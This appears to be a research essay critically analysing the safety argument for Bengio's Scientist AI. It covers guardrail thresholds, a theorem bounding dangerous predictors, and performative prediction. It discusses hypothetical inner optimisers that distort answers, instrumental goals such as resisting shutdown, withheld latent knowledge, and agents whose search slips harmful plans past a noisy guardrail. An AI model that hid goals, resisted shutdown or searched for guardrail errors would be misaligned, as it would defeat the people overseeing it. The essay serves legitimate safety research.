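Outcomes that people care about rarely have such exact counterparts. Swapping labels does not turn a flooded town into a dry one, because floods and dry nights have different causes, effects and probabilities. The shuffles that the definition guarantees act mostly on random noise in the future. How much they protect against a real harm depends on how many of them turn that harm into a different outcome that the predictor's language can describe. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it.

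The design also requires less than the random-walk example might suggest, because only the training process must be invariant, not the partly trained predictor. A network with random weights will almost certainly make lopsided errors, and invariant training may stop before removing them. So the argument still needs an estimate of how likely the remaining errors are to be dangerous.

### The guardrail rule

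The estimate concerns a predictor that works behind a guardrail. The system's designers first specify a harmful event H. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold asks the predictor for the probability of H if it releases the answer and the probability of H if it withholds it. It then compares the log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)):

Δ = logit Q(H | context, do(release)) − logit Q(H | context, do(withhold)).

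The scaffold withholds the answer if Δ is at least α, a threshold that the designers choose. A negative Δ counts as zero.

If an answer raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, it adds 0.69 to the log-odds. If it raises the probability from 0.1% to 5%, it adds 3.96. With α set at 1, the scaffold releases the first answer and withholds the second. In LawZero's own example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. If the probability of harm without the answer were 0.1%, releasing it would add 6.06 to the log-odds.

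Log-odds are sensitive to small increases in the probability of rare harms, which is useful for guarding against catastrophes, but they can understate the added risk when harm is already likely. Raising the probability of harm from 40% to 57% adds only 0.69 to the log-odds, so a guardrail with α set to 1 would release an answer that adds 17 percentage points of risk. The rule also assumes that silence is safe, which is not always true for a system that advises ambulance crews.

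To apply the rule, the predictor must predict what would happen if it gave an answer it may never give. Fornasiere and colleagues describe evaluating such counterfactuals accurately as an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial situations in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data.

The same predictor supplies both harm estimates, so it can disable its own guardrail by underestimating the harm its answers do. The theorem addresses this failure.

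### The theorem and its proof

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its whole deployment, with the guardrail running, would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit A_safe, compared with never answering. They measure the rise with the ideal posterior Pₙ. They then sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by loss, so that predictors in the same band are about equally far from the posterior.

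Theorem 5.26 states that, at every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Some fraction of the randomly initialised networks in each loss band is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest such fraction in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction within a band.

Suppose there are three bands, in which one, four and two random networks in a million are dangerous. R_shell is then four in a million, the highest of the three. If training never multiplies a band's dangerous fraction by more than 50, no band contains more than 200 dangerous predictors in a million, or 0.02%. Training also moves predictors from high-loss bands to low-loss ones, but this cannot push the overall dangerous fraction above 0.02%, because the overall fraction is a weighted average of the fractions in the bands.

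The general proof is the same calculation. Write P_t for probabilities at training step t, and let B run over the bands:

P_t(dangerous) = Σ P_t(dangerous | B) P_t(B) ≤ C_bad × R_shell × Σ P_t(B) = C_bad × R_shell.

The last step holds because every predictor lies in exactly one band, so the probabilities of the bands sum to 1.

The proof is valid, but it is only algebra once one assumes that C_bad is limited. With C_bad at 250,000, the bound in the example would be 100%, which rules out nothing. Assuming that training does not concentrate dangerous predictors is close to assuming that training is unlikely to produce one. The theorem is useful because it divides the safety claim into two narrower claims that people can challenge separately.

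### Why both factors might be small

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues consider a guardrail on a mental-health chatbot, where H is severe harm to many initially healthy users. The harm would build up over long conversations, so the guardrail would have to misjudge many separate replies as safe. They take 100 critical replies for each of 100 users, and suppose that 1% of the predictors in a band misjudge any given reply in the dangerous direction. If the errors are independent, the fraction of predictors that misjudge all 10,000 replies is

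(10⁻²)^10,000 = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues present the figure as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the figure is so small almost entirely because the calculation treats errors as independent. A network answers every question with the same weights, so one fault can affect thousands of answers. Suppose that one predictor in a million has learned that people who sound cheerful are never at risk, and the chatbot has taught all its victims to sound cheerful. That predictor may misjudge all 10,000 replies. About one predictor in a million is then dangerous, however many replies the harm requires.

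An appendix to the paper replaces the independence assumption with a geometric argument. It treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with one dimension for each possible question, and calculates what share of the error falls in the few dimensions that matter for a particular harm. If all directions are equally likely, that share is almost always very small. With 10,000 dimensions of which 100 matter, the expected share is 1%, and the paper's formula puts the chance of a share of 5% or more below 10⁻⁸⁹. According to the appendix, however, the typical share is much larger and the advantage can collapse if the errors that matter lie along directions in which the network can vary widely with little increase in loss. The network with the cheerfulness fault is an example.

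Bengio similarly claimed in a talk (*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*) that agentic predictors take up an exponentially small volume of the space of predictors. This is reassuring only if training does not favor such predictors. Good predictors also take up a tiny volume of that space, and training finds them because minimizing the loss leads to them.

The case for a small C_bad therefore rests on consequence-invariant training giving no signal that separates the dangerous predictors in a band from the harmless ones. Training could still favour dangerous networks by accident, because it responds to features such as the steepness and curvature of the loss around a network, and dangerous networks might happen to share a feature that it favours. Bengio and colleagues expect this effect to grow with the number of errors needed to cause the harm, not with the far larger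 number of possible questions. They propose comparing networks with the same loss to test whether those features predict which ones make harmful patterns of error. If the features predict this well, C_bad could be large.

### What remains unmeasured

Bengio and colleagues say that neither factor can be computed directly in practice. R_shell is especially hard to sample because it includes the low-loss bands, so estimating it requires knowing what share of the random networks that predict the world nearly as well as the posterior would be dangerous. Such networks are so rare that a researcher could initialise networks for a lifetime without finding one. Bengio and colleagues suggest adapting methods from statistical physics that can estimate how common rare states are.

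Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately search for failures, could refute a claim that R_shell is small in a narrow band by finding many dangerous predictors there. A failed search cannot certify that R_shell is small, because the dangerous predictors might just be hard to recognise.

The theorem also assumes that the posterior is good enough. Bengio and colleagues measure danger with the posterior, Pₙ, so a predictor that matches a mistaken posterior counts as safe. If no record in the dataset suggests that a new chemical is toxic, both the posterior and the predictor will miss the hazard. A biased prior or a deliberately skewed dataset could have the same effect, and the paper assumes neither is present.

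*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* makes a related criticism of a different mathematical bound, from earlier work by Bengio and collaborators. That bound used the most pessimistic harm estimate among the theories that remained plausible, and it held only if the true theory of the world was among those the system considered. According to the note, checking this condition amounts to checking that the system's model of the world is adequate, which is much of what the guarantee was meant to establish. Theorem 5.26 avoids that difficulty because its proof never compares the posterior with the truth. But the difficulty returns in establishing that a predictor that is safe according to Pₙ is actually safe, and the condition on C_bad is equally hard to check independently.

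Bengio and colleagues also say that their predictor should not start from a pretrained language model. A developer would have good reason to start from one anyway, because pretraining supplies much of the necessary knowledge of language and the world. But R_shell would then refer to networks that already imitate people, so the fact that coordination is unlikely in random weights would no longer be a reason to expect R_shell to be small. Bengio and colleagues think experiments with such models could provide evidence about the approach, though the models fall outside the stated conditions. On 10 November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the planned system as still under construction.

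LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes a formal case that rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee. *The Case for Scientist AI*, also from LawZero, concludes more boldly that the training "does not produce a schemer", but the theorem supports the more cautious version.

Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result for readers who doubt the condition on C_bad. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the posterior, and its guarded deployment becomes as safe as one that uses the posterior. This result requires no assumption about how training treats dangerous predictors, but it still requires the posterior's deployment to stay within A_safe. It also does not specify how much computing power is enough. The main theorem was meant to cover the imperfect predictors that people will use in practice.

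### A goal-seeking process inside the predictor

Training selects a network for its outputs, and several internal processes can produce the same outputs. One possibility is an inner optimiser, a process that searches for ways to achieve its own objective. Evolution is the usual comparison, since it selected humans for reproduction but produced minds that pursue many other things. A predictor might develop an inner optimiser because searching for good answers helps with many questions. If the optimiser's objective differed from accuracy, the predictor could answer honestly on most questions and distort its answers on the few that mattered to that objective.

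*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* criticises many researchers for responding to this worry by ruling out particular scenarios in which an inner optimiser might arise. It argues that these scenarios were only illustrations, and that safety needs a strong argument that the problem will not occur. By that standard, removing rewards for consequences is not enough, because it rules out only one of the scenarios.

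Bengio and colleagues reply that their bound covers inner optimisers without anyone having to detect them. A predictor that exactly matched the posterior would give no skewed answers, whatever went on inside it. A predictor that did not match it could cause H only by underestimating harm in a coordinated pattern, and the theorem's count includes every predictor that does this, whether because of an inner optimiser or an ordinary mistake.

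This meets the demand for an argument that is not tied to one story, but the difficulty now lies in R_shell and C_bad. An inner optimiser is a compact mechanism that could produce thousands of coordinated errors, so multiplying the probabilities of the separate errors is a poor way to estimate how rare it is. If the general skill of searching lowers the loss, training might also favour networks that have it, including some with the wrong objective. That would raise C_bad even though the loss has no term for consequences.

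Such errors might also barely raise the loss. Suppose the required minimum weight on questions about harm is 1%, and an inner optimiser skews its answers to one in a million of those questions, at a penalty of 10 each. The average loss rises by only 0.0000001. The argument therefore compares predictors with equal loss rather than relying on a low loss to exclude the dangerous ones.

A related worry is that the posterior might give weight to the hypothesis that a hidden, malicious agent produced some of the data. Bengio and colleagues answer that assigning probability to such an agent doesn't turn the predictor into one. The more weight the posterior gives to an agent that would do harm, the higher its harm estimates and the stricter the guardrail. This argument is convincing for the ideal posterior, but for a real network it depends on whether the probability assigned to the agent affects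 the harm estimate.

### Accuracy as a goal

Even a system whose only goal is accurate prediction could be dangerous. It might pursue instrumental subgoals, such as getting more computers to improve its forecasts, resisting shutdown during a calculation, or simplifying the world to make it easier to predict.

Bengio and colleagues answer that training never rewards the predictor for seizing a data centre or simplifying the world to improve its accuracy. The records it is scored on are already fixed, so neither action would change its score on any of them. The predictor's lack of memory between questions also makes such plans harder.

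This argument shows that training would not directly teach the predictor to seize resources, but it does not settle what the predictor has learned. A network that just computes probabilities and one that has accuracy as a goal could give identical answers on the fixed dataset, and so have the same loss. They would differ only if deployment gave the second network a chance to make its forecasts come true, or to gain something that would improve later ones. The argument therefore depends on the claim that networks with such a goal are rare and that training does not favour them. Only experiments can show how often real training produces them.

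### Knowledge that the predictor does not report

A network can represent information internally that its answers don't reflect. For example, its inner layers might encode that a software patch contains a back door while it still reports a 0.1% probability of harm. The problem of getting a model to report what it represents internally is called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

The Explainer provides part of the reply. It produces a plain-language list of the considerations behind an answer, and the predictor assigns a probability to each. For the patch, the considerations might be that it opens a connection, that outsiders could use the connection, and that they would do harm with it. If the predictor gives each of these 90%, given the ones before it, then the probability of harm is at least 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. Reporting 0.1% would contradict these probabilities, and the loss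 penalises contradictions.

That works only if the Explainer mentions the back door. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a network could hold information in a form that never appears as a statement, and they describe ELK as only partly solved. They argue that the safety bound does not require a full solution, because hidden knowledge is dangerous only when it leads to the coordinated errors that the bound already counts.

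In his talk, Bengio made the narrower claim that the system might withhold knowledge but would not lie, so people could trust it when it expressed high confidence. The 2026 paper makes this precise with a property called epistemic caution. For a chosen level ρ, the predictor fails on a question if it gives a probability below ρ/2 when the posterior gives more than ρ, or if it makes the corresponding mistake near certainty. The paper proves that with enough computing power, such failures become a vanishing share of the questions people ask. But the proof assumes that the predictor converges to the posterior on nearly all of those questions, which is already most of the conclusion. Even a vanishing share can include the few questions on which a catastrophe depends.

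The guardrail benefits only if the level ρ is strict. Suppose a predictor reports a 0.1% chance of harm when the posterior gives 5%. At ρ = 0.1 this does not count as a failure, because 5% is below the 10% cutoff, but at ρ = 0.04 it does. The guardrail would release the answer at 0.1% and withhold it at 5%, because 5% adds 3.96 to the log-odds relative to the 0.1% baseline. A predictor that leaves out information it has about the patch is therefore safe only if it also reports enough uncertainty to trigger the guardrail.

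## Predictions that change what they predict

Even a predictor that honestly reports all its uncertainty can influence events, because people act on its answers, as they did when they bought all the sandbags in the shops after the forecast. A bank run is a more serious example of performative prediction.

Suppose a newspaper publishes an oracle's estimate of the chance that a certain bank will suffer a run this month. If the figure is below 0.3, depositors stay calm and the true chance is 0.05. If it is 0.3 or higher, many of them rush to withdraw their savings and the true chance is 0.9. A published estimate of 0.2 would therefore be too high, and one of 0.5 would be too low. Only 0.05 and 0.9 are still accurate after people have read them, and such figures are called fixed points.

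If the newspaper did this for 1,000 similar banks, always publishing 0.05 would lead to about 50 runs and always publishing 0.9 would lead to about 900. An auditor who compared forecasts with outcomes would find both policies perfectly calibrated, so the network's random starting weights could determine whether about 850 more banks have runs.

The problem is much older than AI. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces it to a long debate about whether anyone can predict social events. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that an accurate public prediction exists if people's reaction varies continuously with the announced figure. But there may be several such predictions, as with the bank.

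### What a reward for accuracy favours

Developers often train forecasters with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score for reporting one's true belief, provided the report does not affect the outcome. One such rule is the squared penalty (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if a bank run happens and 0 if it does not. An accurate forecast of p has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 for a forecast of 0.05 and 0.09 for a forecast of 0.9. A system trained on the results of its own published forecasts would learn to keep depositors calm only because calm is easier to predict. If a panic made a run 98% likely instead of 90%, an accurate forecast's expected penalty would fall to 0.0196, and the same training would favour causing the run.

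Such training can also reward false forecasts. Suppose the chance of a run is 15% plus half of whatever figure the newspaper publishes. The only accurate forecast is the fixed point, 30%, which has an expected penalty of 0.21. Publishing 0% lowers the true chance to 15% and has an expected penalty of 0.15, so the false forecast scores better.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that every strictly proper scoring rule has this flaw in some situations. They also proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. For yes-or-no questions, they constructed rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as one likes. But these rules are impractical. In the example above, keeping the error within a percentage point would require their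 rule to weight mistakes near a probability of two-thirds about 360 times as heavily as mistakes near one-half. The rule would still favour either the highest or lowest fixed point. For questions with three or more outcomes, they proved that no rule can achieve arbitrarily small errors.

Chan (2022) had already found, in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation. Chan also proposed a simple class of rules that avoids this problem in a model with audits. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the model covers only yes-or-no predictions and particular kinds of reaction.

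*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and colleagues, suggests a test of whether a model favors predictable outcomes. The tester tells the model that a laboratory will try to follow the model's answer, then asks which experiment the laboratory will run next and what the result will be. The tester then repeats the question but says that the laboratory will ignore the answer. A model that names simple experiments only in the first case may be choosing answers that are easy to make come true. This evidence would be suggestive at best, because the model might instead be predicting that people can manage only simple experiments.

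Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove this incentive from Scientist AI, but the bank example still has two fixed points, and something has to determine which one the AI predicts.

### The oracle scored on unread answers

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes an older remedy, the counterfactual oracle. The design assumes a very pessimistic case, in which a superintelligent oracle maximises its reward and knows at least one answer that would get it released from confinement.

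Their system occasionally hides an answer from everyone, which they call an erasure. An automated judge then waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, the oracle receives no reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where o is the answer, F is the quantity in question, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 if the system erases the answer and 0 if it does not. The best strategy is to report the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads the answer. Manipulating a reader earns nothing. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a diagram in which the actual state of the world no longer affects the reward.

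This protection makes the oracle less useful. The oracle learns only from questions whose answers are erased, so if the system erases 1% of answers, 10,000 questions provide 100 training examples. The judge must also be able to find out the correct answer to those questions. If a hospital asks whether a treatment will work and the system erases the answer, somebody still has to give the treatment and measure the result.

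People must also accept a blank screen without asking again, which an organisation that relied on oracles every day would find hard. If a ministry responds to a blank screen by asking a second oracle, the first oracle's "unread" world is one in which the ministry reads the second oracle's answer, and the first oracle may be predicting the effects of that answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) repeats this warning for a later version of the design.

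The answers can also be wrong when people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became the sum of 70% of what it would otherwise have been and 60% of the prediction. For a company that would otherwise have made 6, the network learned to predict 6, and the company then made 7.8. A prediction of 10.5 would have come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but stayed well above zero on those that people read.

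Suppose rumours are already circulating, and the chance of a run on the bank is 0.4 if the newspaper publishes nothing. The counterfactual oracle answers 0.4, the newspaper prints it, and the chance rises to 0.9. The oracle had no incentive to cause a run, but its answer made one much more likely. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) similarly warns that an oracle unaware of its own situation could produce a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy.

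### The objection that the forecast is for the wrong world

Bengio and colleagues similarly proposed that the 2025 version of Scientist AI could make predictions for an imagined world in which it did not exist or had no effect on anything else. They suggested a guardrail to withhold answers that would influence the world in unacceptable ways, for example by swaying an election. Heitzig says that Fornasiere and colleagues also recommend asking only counterfactual questions.

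Critics object that a predictor that ignores its own influence describes a world different from the real one. Heitzig points out that people who ask a question know they will read the answer, so the assumption that nobody reads it is false from the start. The objection is correct for the 2025 version, and the error can be large when the outcome depends on what readers believe, as the gap between 0.4 and 0.9 shows. Assuming that the AI does not exist could make the error worse, since a widely used oracle would affect prices, research and public policy, and a world without it would differ more from the real one every year.

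The objection matters much less for questions whose answers readers cannot affect, such as the melting point of an alloy. Sometimes the counterfactual answer is what people need. For example, a town wants to know how likely a flood is if nobody acts, even though it intends to act once it has the answer.

Having many copies of the system creates a further difficulty. In the discussion under the summary of the 2025 paper, a commenter argued that counterfactual questions fail if AIs collude. The copies would not need to communicate for this to happen, because a copy that ignores only its own influence may still be predicting a world influenced by the others' answers.

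### Announcements as interventions

In the 2026 version, the predictor is supposed to account for its own influence. Bengio and colleagues treat a published answer as an intervention, written do(announce q), where q is the announced probability. The scaffold can query the predictor for the chance of a run if the newspaper announces 0.05, if it announces 0.9, or if it announces nothing. In the rumour example, the correct answers are 0.05, 0.9 and 0.4, respectively. Each question has a single correct answer, so the predictor does not have to choose a fixed point.

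As in the floodgate example, the do notation stops the predictor from treating the action as evidence. Without it, the predictor might infer from its own announcement of 0.9 that the bank was insolvent, because newspapers usually publish alarming forecasts about banks that are already in trouble. Bengio and colleagues also require that no training signal pass back through the announced value, so later events cannot reward the predictor for choosing it.

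A published answer q is self-consistent if

q = Q(run | context, do(announce q)).

The predictor answers questions of the kind on the right-hand side, and the scaffold searches for values of q that satisfy the equation. The objection about the wrong world does not apply to this version if the predictor correctly estimates how people would react to figures, including those the newspaper never publishes. The same open problem arises with answers that the guardrail withholds.

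### Choosing among accurate answers

When several answers are self-consistent, Bengio and colleagues require the scaffold to choose among them by explicit, audited criteria. These can include how closely an answer satisfies the equation, how well calibrated the predictor is on the fixed dataset, and how much harm is predicted to follow. If the designers have named a bank run as the harm, the last criterion selects 0.05.

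The guardrail sometimes settles this choice before the scaffold's criteria apply. If the chance of a run without an announcement is 0.4, announcing 0.9 adds 2.6 to the log-odds, and a guardrail with a threshold of 1 blocks it. If that chance is already 0.85, announcing 0.9 adds only 0.46, so the guardrail would allow either figure and the choice would depend on the scaffold's criteria.

If a scaffold publishes 0.05 because that makes the bank more likely to survive, it is choosing an output for its expected outcome. This is a small amount of agency, but it is in code that people can inspect, which seems better for something like a bank run than leaving the choice to unexamined features of a neural network. The criterion could fail, however, if depositors learned that the scaffold always picks the most reassuring figure it can. They might stop trusting a forecast of 0.05, which might then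 no longer be a fixed point.

The harm criterion also does not help when the accurate answers differ mainly in who benefits, as with a sales forecast that could make either of two rival products the market leader. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that firms with a lot of "performative power", the ability to steer people through predictions, can steer them toward more profitable outcomes. An owner could do this openly, with a written criterion that any auditor could read, so an audit would need to check both whether the criterion is acceptable and whether the code follows it.

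Sometimes there is no self-consistent answer. Suppose a town lays sandbags if the forecast chance of a flood is 50% or more, which lowers the actual chance to 10%. After any lower forecast it does nothing, and the chance is 80%. No forecast is accurate once people have read it. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the scaffold can then pick the answer that comes closest to satisfying the equation. In whole percentages, that is 49%, which is wrong by 31 points, while 50% is wrong by 40. The town would then lay no sandbags and face an 80% chance of a flood. The guardrail would not block the forecast, because if publishing nothing also leaves the chance at 80%, the forecast adds no harm.

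The town would do better to ask for two forecasts, one with sandbags and one without. The predictor could answer 10% and 80%, and both would remain accurate whatever the town decided. This works because the town can choose whether to use sandbags. It helps less with the bank, where thousands of depositors are each trying to guess what the others will do.

### Reporting a range instead

Heitzig proposes removing the scaffold's freedom to choose by having it report a set of probabilities. Let f(C) be the chance of the event after the oracle announces the set C. The oracle reports the smallest set that satisfies

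C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

People may act on any subset of the reported set, and the reported set must contain every probability that could result and no others. A theorem about ordered sets guarantees that a smallest such set exists. The empty set, which represents no report, is a subset of every set, so this smallest set always includes the probability of the event when the oracle reports nothing.

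If the answer has to be an interval, the oracle can often find one easily. It starts with the chance of the event if it says nothing, works out what the chance would be if it announced that figure, and repeats this with each result until the figure stops changing. In the example of the bank rumours, the figure goes from 0.4 to 0.9 and stays there, so the oracle reports 40% to 90%. If the chance without an announcement were 0.1, the figure would go to 0.05 and the oracle would report 5% to 10%. This method assumes that announcing a range never leads to a chance outside the span of those that would result from announcing the individual figures in it.

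The method removes the choice but deliberately leaves the influence, because Heitzig argues that people consult oracles in order to act on the answers. Depositors who read "40% to 90%" would probably still rush to the bank. The starting point can also bias the answer. In Heitzig's main example, a startup has a 40% chance of success if the oracle is silent, and announcements of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true. The smallest set contains 10% but not 80% or 90%.

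Heitzig offers a second version that includes every single-number fixed point. It gives 10% to 90% for the startup and would give 5% to 90% for the bank, which favors none of the possibilities but gives depositors almost no information. Heitzig leaves open which version is better, so a developer would still have to choose, but could do so once, in advance, for all questions.

### Effects that enter the next dataset

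A predictor's answers can still affect the data used in the next training run. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the general cycle in which a developer trains a model, its use changes the data, and the developer has to retrain it.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that simple versions of this cycle can settle on fixed points. Suppose each new forecast for the bank equals the frequency of runs that followed the previous one. If the first forecast is 0.25, runs occur 5% of the time, so the next forecast is 0.05, and it stays there. If the first forecast is 0.35, the next is 0.9 and stays there. A ten-point difference at the start, perhaps caused by a gap in the data, becomes an 85-point difference that all later data confirm. This kind of training can settle on a very bad fixed point, but Oesterheld and colleagues think it could be safer than rewarding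 the best score, because it does not select a fixed point to serve any goal.

Scientist AI has some protection, because its records can include what the newspaper announced. The next predictor can then attribute some of the runs to the forecasts rather than to weak banks. But if the newspaper has published 0.9 for years, the records contain no examples of what happens after it publishes 0.05. A good posterior would reflect uncertainty about this, and more records of the same kind would do little to reduce it. The newspaper could learn more by occasionally varying or withholding its forecasts, much as the counterfactual oracle does with erasures, but these experiments would put people's savings at risk.

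The effects of past answers can also mislead the people who evaluate the system. In one experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 participants made the same kind of choice in five rounds and saw after each round what an AI had predicted. The AI's prediction method never changed, but its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because the participants adapted to its predictions. Anyone who saw only these figures might have concluded that the AI was improving.

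A developer who kept whichever predictor had been most accurate in use could therefore end up favouring predictors that make their own forecasts come true. Consequence-invariant training rules this out, but the rule is harder to enforce on a company than in a training program, because a company tends to drop products whose forecasts fail and copy those whose forecasts succeed. A company that did this over many versions would be selecting for influence even if every training run followed the rules. It could reduce the risk by comparing versions only on questions whose outcomes their forecasts could not have affected, such as the results of experiments finished but not yet published.

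## Whether an agent built on an honest predictor would stay safe

An agent built on a single predictor uses it to score many actions, then takes the one with the best score. It is therefore selecting among one predictor's answers, whereas a company that keeps whichever predictor has been most accurate in use is selecting among predictors. Bengio's plans now include such an agent, and its safety depends partly on how the predictor's errors affect which action it chooses.

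### The claim of April 2026

Wiblin says the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI used to be that people want agents and Scientist AI isn't one. On 16 April 2026, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he could turn the honest predictor into an agent with "the same kind of safety guarantees".

The design adds a safety condition to the agent's queries. For each possible action, the system estimates the probability of achieving both the user's goal, such as keeping a town dry, and a safety goal, such as ensuring that nobody downstream drowns. The agent chooses its actions based on these estimates. The developer jointly trains one neural network to make these estimates and to answer the guardrail's questions about harm.

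Bengio favors training the policy and the guardrail together because a separately trained policy might be much cleverer than the guardrail. Reinforcement learning could then teach the policy to propose actions that the guardrail wrongly judges safe, especially if the policy had records of what the guardrail had blocked. Bengio called a fully adversarial contest between the two "hopeless", because no guardrail is perfect. A developer who controls both can avoid this contest by not optimizing the policy hard where the guardrail is unreliable.

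Bengio said that the agent, like the predictor, would have an exponentially small probability of achieving a "challenging and harmful" goal, meaning one that a network with random weights could reach only by extraordinary luck. But a useful agent also has to do many things that such a network could not, such as running a town's flood defences. A proof must therefore show that training makes the agent good at the useful things without making it good at the harmful ones. This problem does not arise in the argument for the predictor, because the predictor's training does not push it toward any outcome.

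No published paper appears to contain such a proof as of early December 2026. In their 2026 paper, published after the interview, Bengio and colleagues leave safety cases for agentic scaffolds to future work. In *AI Safety*, from September, Qinghua Lu and Bengio again pair the predictor with an external scaffold but offer no new guarantee for the combination. LawZero's research page listed no paper on the agentic version in late November, but this is weak evidence because the page also omitted the 2026 paper on the predictor.

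### Selecting for the predictor's errors

Suppose a floodgate agent compares several equally good actions, and the predictor scores each at its true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors average out, but the agent takes the action with the highest score, which is the one with the largest error in its favour. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

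If the scores are log-odds and every action really has a 50% chance of success, the chosen action typically looks like this:

| Actions compared | Average overestimate, in standard deviations | Apparent chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 96% |

For the 9.8 million floodgate plans in the earlier example, the overestimate would be about 5.3 standard deviations, and a 50% chance would be estimated as 99.5%.

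Overestimating success often does little damage. The agent in the table loses nothing, because all its options are equally good. If the true values differ widely, the agent mostly selects actions that really are good. For example, if the true values have a standard deviation of 3, the best-looking of 1,000 actions is overrated by about 1 but is still about 9 better than average.

Errors about harm are more serious. Suppose the guardrail blocks any action that appears to add 1 or more to the log-odds of a disaster, and an agent is considering 100 actions that would each really add 3. If the guardrail's errors also have a standard deviation of 1, it has a 98% chance of blocking each action but a 90% chance of letting at least one through. An agent whose goal favours such actions can then take one that gets through.

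This can happen without any intention to get around the guardrail. In the setup Lu and Bengio describe, the software that controls the agent's access can send a risky plan back for revision. That is sensible if the number of revisions is small. But if the software keeps sending plans back until one passes, each revision is another chance for an error to let a harmful plan through.

Selection also weakens the argument that dangerous predictors are rare. The figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ in the mental-health example assumes that the 10,000 critical replies are fixed and that 1% of predictors misjudge any one of them. Suppose instead that the chatbot has 1,000 harmful alternatives for each reply and uses any that the guardrail passes. The fraction of predictors that would pass at least one alternative at every step is

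(1 − 0.99^1,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.65.

The example makes an extreme assumption, that there are a thousand harmful alternatives at every step, and it treats errors as independent, which real errors are not. But it shows that a predictor's errors can cause harm without being coordinated if a search can find and combine them. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, from September 2026, Bengio observed that a goal-seeking system searches for the actions most likely to achieve its goals, and that larger models trained for longer search better. A better search through a predictor's answers would find more errors as well as more good actions.

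### Exact and approximate posteriors

An agent that used the exact posterior would not overrate its choices in this way. Let I be all the information it has, pᵢ the posterior probability that action i would succeed, and c the action it chooses. The agent makes its choice using only I, so knowing which action it chose adds nothing to I. Therefore

P(c succeeds | I) = p_c,

however many actions it compared.

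The posterior achieves this by discounting noisy evidence before the options are compared. Suppose an engineer tests 1,000 pumps whose true quality has a standard deviation of 1, using a test whose error also has a standard deviation of 1. The best test result will be about 4.6 above average, but the pump that earned it will be only about 2.3 above average. A Bayesian who knows both standard deviations halves every result before comparing them, because half of the variation is noise, and so expects 2.3 from the best pump. If the Bayesian knew that all the pumps were equally good, the test results would not change the estimates. This correction works on average over the possibilities that the prior allows, so a bad prior can still lead to overrated choices.

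A trained network returns Q = Pₙ + e, where Pₙ is the posterior and e is the network's approximation error. The posterior accounts for noise in the data but not for e, so choosing the action with the highest Q favours actions with a high e.

Bengio and colleagues' epistemic caution result does not prevent this, because it still allows overconfidence on rare questions. Suppose the predictor is accurate except on one action in 10,000, to which it gives a 99% chance of success when the posterior gives 1%. An auditor who tests 100 random actions has a 99% chance of finding no such error, but an agent that compares 50,000 actions has a 99% chance of encountering at least one, and it will take an action the predictor has overrated unless some other action scores higher.

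A less greedy agent would be less affected by this. Suppose it chooses each action with a probability proportional to the predictor's estimate of its success. This is equivalent to treating all the actions as equally likely beforehand, then sampling one given that it succeeded. If the actions have small and equal chances of success, and the errors in the logarithms of those chances have a standard deviation of 1, the predictor overestimates the logarithm for the chosen action by about 1 on average, whether the agent compares a thousand actions or a million. Bengio may have a design like this in mind when he describes the policy in terms of the "probability of actions". The drawback is that the agent often passes over the action with the highest estimate, which is sometimes the best one.

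### Rejecting uncertain questions

Bengio proposes two remedies for the guardrail's mistakes. The first is to have the network estimate how reliable each answer is, so that the scaffold can reject questions with unreliable answers. The second is to train the policy not to optimise heavily where the guardrail is unsure.

Both should help when the network's uncertainty is high wherever its predictions are unreliable. An action unlike anything in the data should produce high uncertainty, and excluding such actions would remove many of the worst errors. But the remaining errors are then ones the network makes with low uncertainty, and the agent's selection favours them. Suppose 10,000 candidate actions include 100 harmful ones that the guardrail rates as safe, and the uncertainty check catches 95% of these. About five remain, and if one of them looks best, the agent will choose it. The chance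 that none remains is 0.6%. It rises to 90% if the check catches 99.9%, so the check has to be more reliable when the agent considers more actions.

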